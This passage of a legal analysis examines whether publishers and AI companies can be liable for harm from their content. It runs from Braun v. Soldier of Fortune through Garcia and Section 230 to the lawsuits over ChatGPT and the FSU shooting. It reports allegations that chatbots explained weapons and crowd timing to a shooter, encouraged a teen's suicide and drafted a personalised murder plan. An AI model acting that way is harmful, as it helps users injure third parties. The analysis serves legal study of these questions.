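A negligence claim did succeed against *Soldier of Fortune*, the magazine that Lund's former partner had founded. In 1985 it ran an advertisement by Michael Savage, who called himself a "gun for hire" and a "professional mercenary", promised privacy and said he would consider all jobs. Savage testified that he had wanted only lawful work, but that most of the 30 to 40 calls he received each week were about crimes such as murder and kidnapping. Two callers wanted to kill Richard Braun, a business partner of one of them.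 An associate of Savage's shot Braun dead outside his home near Atlanta and wounded Braun's sixteen-year-old son.

The sons won at trial, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment of $4.375 million. Judge Anderson (1992), in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc*, began with Georgia's ordinary negligence law, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In the usual notation, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden, P the probability of harm without the precaution and L the size of the loss.

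Anderson thought that this test alone might frighten publishers into rejecting lawful advertisements, so he approved a "modified" negligence standard. Under that standard, a publisher is liable only if a substantial danger to the public is apparent from the face of the advertisement, without investigation. The sons did not have to prove that the magazine wanted a murder or even knew that Savage would agree to commit one.

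*Soldier of Fortune* had won a similar case three years earlier, when the Fifth Circuit threw out a $9.4 million verdict in *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (Davis, 1989). A husband had hired his wife's killer through an advertisement offering former marines for "high risk assignments". The trial judge had let the jury find the magazine liable if a reasonable publisher could have read the advertisement as an offer to commit crimes. Anderson agreed that this standard was too strict, because almost any advertisement might involve something illegal. The cases are close enough that Judge Jesse Eschbach, dissenting in *Braun*, accepted Anderson's legal standard but found Savage's wording ambiguous too.

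*Braun* is compatible with *Winter*, because both courts refused to make publishers investigate. *Braun* also concerned commercial speech, which has no constitutional protection when it proposes an illegal transaction. A plaintiff who cites *Braun* against a textbook publisher therefore has to explain why a rule for advertisements should apply to the information in a textbook. *Braun* fits AI companies only in part. Their systems' answers are not advertisements, but a user's message may reveal a violent plan as plainly as the wording of Savage's advertisement did.

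### *Garcia* and the move from content to design

People who sue chatbot makers usually try to avoid *Winter* by saying that they object to how the company built its system, not to the ideas in the conversation. Megan Garcia made this argument after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, and she blamed a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, where the app's founders had earlier worked on the underlying technology.

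Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, its motion relied on a long line of decisions dismissing negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led minors to suicide or homicide. The company also argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

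Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando ruled against Character Technologies on its motion on May 21, 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to a report published by the Free Speech Center, but she did not hold that it isn't speech. She also decided that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive whatever speech the chatbots produce, which leaves it a constitutional defence for later.

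Her ruling on products was also limited. As Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains, she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, but not where it was in the app's ideas or expressions. Sneed divided the book in the same way, separating its paper and print from its ideas and expression.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She let an aiding and abetting claim against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the system, and that its employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's words. Conway thought this could show that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a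 defective product. Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not, at that early stage, consider evidence of anything Google had done since 2021 to fix the problem. The claim also differs from the one in *Rice* because Google allegedly assisted another company's sale of a defective product, so Garcia did not have to show that Google knew anything about a user's plans.

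Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the best-known ruling in this field, like *Rice*, comes from a case in which no jury decided the facts.

The question is now before California courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his conversations with ChatGPT, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Seven more suits against the company reached California courts that month, and *Raine* is now part of a consolidated group of cases. State judges will give *Winter* weight because Sneed was applying California law, but they do not have to follow a federal court's reading of it.

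### Whether an answering machine is like a book

The civil-liberties group FIRE thinks Conway erred at the first step. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the group calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Winter* provides a good argument for this position. A language model's main function is to choose words, so a complaint that it should have chosen different ones is about content even if the lawyer calls it a design defect. Sneed had already refused to let plaintiffs revive a duty by renaming it. And if companies were liable for every harmful answer, however careful they had been, they would have reason to refuse students and safety engineers as well as criminals.

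The case for treating chatbots differently is that they differ from books in ways that matter to Sneed's and Volokh's reasoning. Putnam had no part in writing the mushroom guide, whereas an AI company trains the system that composes the answer. Volokh would protect the chemistry publisher because it cannot choose its readers, but a chatbot replies to one person at a time, often after that person has explained why he is asking, and it can refuse him while still answering everyone else. Investigating every fact in every book would have been a heavy burden on Putnam. Filtering requests in which a user states a violent plan is a much smaller one, and many AI companies already use filters of some kind.

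These differences make a good case for negligence but a weaker one for strict liability. In the formula that Anderson used, the burden of refusing an openly murderous request is close to zero, while the burden of refusing every chemistry question that a murderer might also ask is very large and falls mostly on lawful users. Strict liability treats the two cases alike if the dangerous answer itself counts as the defect. American courts often soften the rule for design claims by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which restores much of the negligence inquiry.

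Conway's line between design and expression also helps some plaintiffs more than others. A parent can complain about an app's failure to check a child's age without objecting to any particular sentence, but the family of someone killed with the help of a chatbot's instructions will usually have to object to the instructions themselves.

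## Whether the ruling reaches chatbots and other general-purpose AI

Anyone who sues over dangerous instructions has to show who gave them and what that person intended or knew. The first was easy to show in *Rice* because Paladin chose to publish *Hit Man* and its staff could read every page before selling it. A chatbot composes each answer on request, and usually no employee reads it.

### Who speaks and who intends

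In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) discussed *Rice* using a hypothetical in which a user asks a model for a manual on becoming a hitman, follows it and kills someone. If a human had written the manual, *Rice* would be a precedent for suing the author. Since a model wrote it, they thought it would be nearly impossible to prove that the developer had the required state of mind.

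Proving that the company acted is easier. The plaintiff has to sue the company that runs the software, since software can't be sued. Courts in some copyright cases have held that when software responds automatically to a request, the user has acted, not the software's owner. Henderson and colleagues expected courts to reject this argument for generative AI, because a company designs its model to answer prompts even if nobody there decides each answer. That seems right. They were less sure about cases where a user defeats a model's safeguards with an elaborate trick, since a court might blame only the user.

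Intent is harder to establish because, as Henderson and colleagues put it, AI "doesn't 'intend' anything". A court has to look for purpose or knowledge among the people who train, sell and supervise the model, and most of them know nothing about a given conversation.

Whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech is a separate question. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, were inclined to say that it is, for three reasons. The company shapes the answers through its choice of training data and human feedback, much as a newspaper owner shapes reporting by hiring editors. Users also rely on AI to prepare their own speech, as they might use a camera. The third reason, on which they put the most weight, is users' right to receive information, which does not depend on who the speaker is. Americans may read foreign government propaganda and the works of dead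 authors such as Machiavelli, although neither those governments nor those authors have First Amendment rights.

If this is correct, an AI company starts with the same constitutional defence as Paladin, and a plaintiff must show that the answer was part of a crime. The argument from users' rights doesn't imply that the company had a purpose of its own, so it doesn't help a plaintiff prove one. The newspaper comparison is riskier for the company, because the more firmly it claims an answer as its own expression, the harder it is to deny any connection to that answer.

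A further question is whether chatbot companies have a duty to identify likely misuse and users with bad motives. Rinkerman (2026) treats this question as central in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, a survey of the recent Florida cases. It is a question about negligence that *Rice* does not answer.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act could end some of these suits before a court considers intent. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so people generally cannot sue a social network over what its users post.

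Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, and a model that writes new sentences does not fit that description well. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch assumed that the statute would not protect AI that generates poetry or polemics, and two of the statute's drafters have said it does not cover chatbots. Henderson and colleagues thought the answer would depend on the system's design. A system that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, which courts have usually protected, while one that composes its own text probably loses the immunity.

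They also noticed a perverse incentive. A company that hires people to correct its model's dangerous answers contributes more to the text, and so has a weaker claim to immunity than a company that leaves the model alone. They argued that courts should not hold a company more liable for trying in good faith to remove harmful material.

### Why knowing about some users is not purpose

Every large AI company knows that some of its users will attempt crimes. The Supreme Court has decided three cases involving businesses in a similar position since 2023, and the businesses won each time.

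In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused social media companies of aiding and abetting terrorism. The Supreme Court held that the companies were not liable merely because they knew ISIS used their platforms. ISIS had used ordinary features open to everyone, and the relatives could not connect the companies' algorithms closely enough to the attack. The Court left room for a case in which a company deliberately promoted a terrorist group's content. It also suggested that a plaintiff might need less proof of a guilty state of mind where the help was more direct, active and substantial.

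This last point could help people who sue AI companies, because a tailored answer to a question about a weapon is more direct help than a recommended video. But a chatbot that answers everyone under the same rules also resembles the platforms in *Taamneh*, which had not singled out ISIS for favourable treatment.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping rogue dealers supply drug cartels. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and the Court thought that continuing to supply dealers in general showed indifference at most. It also refused to infer a criminal purpose from gun designs that appealed to cartels, because the same designs could appeal to law-abiding buyers. Luttig had been more willing to infer such a purpose from Paladin's catalogue, although that catalogue advertised the crime itself.

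*Cox v. Sony* (2026) goes further because music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, notices identifying accounts used for illegal copying, and Cox had kept many of them connected. The Court still held that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' copyright infringement. A provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, and a plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it.

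These decisions interpret federal law on terrorism, guns and copyright, so they do not bind a state court applying state law to a murder. None of them decides what counts as negligence. But all three draw on general principles of accomplice liability, and they make a court very unlikely to infer a purpose to aid crime from the mere release of a general-purpose system.

Henderson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from *Rice* and *Taamneh* alone. They expected the two decisions to rule out aiding and abetting liability in all but the most extreme AI cases. One exception they imagined was a company that told its human raters to reward helpful answers to every request, even requests for help with crimes. But that instruction looks more like indifference to crime than a purpose of aiding it, and after *Smith & Wesson* a court would probably treat it that way.

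### The four grounds applied to three defendants

Luttig's four grounds for inferring purpose were the book's declared aim, its promotion of murder, its marketing and its lack of any genuine lawful use. None of them fits the maker of a general chatbot. The company offers help with homework, code and letters, does not praise murder and advertises to the general public, and nearly all of its users have lawful aims. A plaintiff might show that the company rushed its product out or designed it to keep people talking. That would be evidence of carelessness or greed, but neither shows that the company wanted anyone to die.

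A seller who retrains a model to plan violent crimes and advertises it to criminals is in much the same position as Paladin. The seller has declared a criminal purpose for the product, used advertising that mainly attracts criminals, and removed refusals that would hardly inconvenience lawful users. Henderson and colleagues also thought that people who retrain models for harmful ends could meet the standard, if a plaintiff proved their state of mind. It should not matter that the seller never saw the particular answer a murderer used, because Paladin had never heard of Perry's plan. The company that built the original model would still be a general supplier, unless it had joined the seller's scheme.

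The four grounds are of little use in a case against a company whose staff have flagged one dangerous user. They help to show what a business wanted from its customers as a group, but the case against this company would rest on what it knew about one of them. Paladin conceded purpose for the motion but knew nothing about Perry's plans. An AI company may not want its users to commit crimes and still have a detailed warning about a user who later commits one.

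*Rice* does not decide whether such a warning is enough, because Luttig was discussing unknown readers when he assumed that publishers who merely know of misuse are protected. Volokh's proposal and the 1999 statute on explosives and similar weapons both treat knowledge about one particular person as sufficient.

A company would cite *Cox*, where specific notices were not enough to make the internet provider liable. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot can tailor its answer to the planned crime, while an internet connection is the same whatever the subscriber does with it. Still, *Cox* makes it risky to assume that a flagged account proves the company had the intent needed for aiding and abetting.

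The plaintiff would also have to show that someone at the company knew of the plan before the model helped with it. An automatic alert is better evidence of this than an unread message on a server, and an employee's note that the user appears to be planning an attack is better still.

Henderson and colleagues worried that basing liability on knowledge would discourage companies from looking for dangers, since every correction creates evidence that they knew about one. Negligence law can have the opposite effect, because a company that looks for threats and acts on them can use this as evidence of reasonable care.

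### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and wounded others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, and intend to seek the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). His trial will not begin until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*), so no jury has decided what he did or how he used ChatGPT.

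Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on May 10, 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT in which he discussed loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. According to her, ChatGPT also:

- identified guns from his photographs and explained how to operate them
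- answered questions about the lethality of gunshot wounds
- discussed how many victims a shooting needs to attract national coverage
- described when the student union was busiest
- explained, on the day of the attack, how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the shooter

Joshi relies on the whole pattern rather than one open confession, arguing that any thinking person who saw all this together would have concluded that Ikner was planning to hurt people. Taken alone, each question has innocent explanations. Gun owners ask how guns work, students ask when a building is busy, and after a school shooting many people wonder what makes the news. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes this argument and describes the answers as neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal a murderous intent. The argument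 is persuasive about most of the individual questions but less so about the whole sequence, especially if the logs confirm the final exchanges.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers based on public information and did not encourage violence, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*. The defence that information is public would not protect someone who meant to help a murderer, as the Department of Justice's example of the bank blueprints shows. It is stronger for a company without that purpose, because public availability suggests that the answers made little difference.

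Joshi's account raises a causation problem. She alleges that Ikner consulted ChatGPT about his shotgun just before the attack, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and he switched to a pistol. ChatGPT had allegedly explained the pistol too, so this does not defeat her claim, but she will have to show which answers contributed to her husband's death. Elizabeth Mall, a survivor, goes further, alleging in *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That is hard to believe on the facts alleged so far, since he already had the guns and attended the university.

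### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". That comparison leaves out intent, because a person who answered the same questions without realising what Ikner planned would not normally be an accomplice. Uthmeier would have to prove the necessary state of mind within OpenAI. The public allegations do not show that any employee knew about Ikner before the shooting.

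His office has also brought a civil case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI's safeguards are inadequate and that the company has created a public nuisance (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). In September 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The suit relies on consumer-protection law, so the state can pursue it without proving that OpenAI was an accomplice to murder.

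### The victims' suits and the motion to dismiss

Mall sued on July 14, 2026, and another survivor, Madison Askins, filed a parallel complaint the same day (*Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Reese Gourley sued in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) lists Joshi's main claims as negligence, gross negligence, strict product liability, negligent entrustment and wrongful death. Negligent entrustment means carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. The list does not include aiding and abetting, the main claim in *Rice*.

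That choice fits the facts she alleges. Joshi says OpenAI "should have realized" where the conversations were leading, which is a claim about foreseeability. She also alleges that ChatGPT never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. This may support a claim that OpenAI designed its safeguards badly, but it undercuts any claim that its staff knowingly helped Ikner, because they are less likely to have known about conversations that were never sent to them.

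Mall quotes an OpenAI statement that the company sends conversations to trained reviewers when it detects users planning to harm others, and that it may contact the police about an imminent threat. The statement is useful evidence that a precaution was feasible. But OpenAI published it in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it does not by itself show what the company did in April.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It argues that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

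If the judge reaches the First Amendment, *Rice* may help OpenAI more than Joshi. She could cite it to show that instructions are not automatically protected, but OpenAI could cite Luttig's assumption that foreseeability, or even knowledge of possible misuse, may not be enough for liability. *Braun*, the "gun for hire" case, is more promising for her because it allowed liability for negligence and comes from the Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in Florida. Joshi would have to persuade the judge to extend a rule about advertisements to chatbot answers. She would then have to show that the danger was apparent from the messages without further investigation, and OpenAI can respond that no single message made it apparent.

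The duty question is also difficult. In *Garcia*, another Florida case, Judge Conway found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a duty of care, but the person who died was the chatbot's user. Chabba was a stranger whom a user allegedly shot, and courts are usually more reluctant to hold a business responsible for a customer's deliberate crime.

### A flagged account and a personalised plan

In February 2026 a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had flagged and banned the shooter's account months earlier but did not tell the police. The families therefore allege that OpenAI knew about a particular person, while neither *Rice* nor the public allegations about FSU involve such knowledge.

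Even so, their complaint is mostly that the company said nothing. A company that closes a user's account has stopped assisting the user through that account. It is liable for then staying silent only if it had a duty to speak, which is a question of negligence law.

A North Carolina suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him and escaping punishment, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. *Hit Man* offered the same kind of help, but if the logs support the allegation, ChatGPT's was more specific than anything Paladin sold to Perry because it was tailored to one user and one intended victim. A plaintiff relying on *Rice* would still need evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted the murder to happen, or at least a court willing to accept knowledge of the woman's plan instead.
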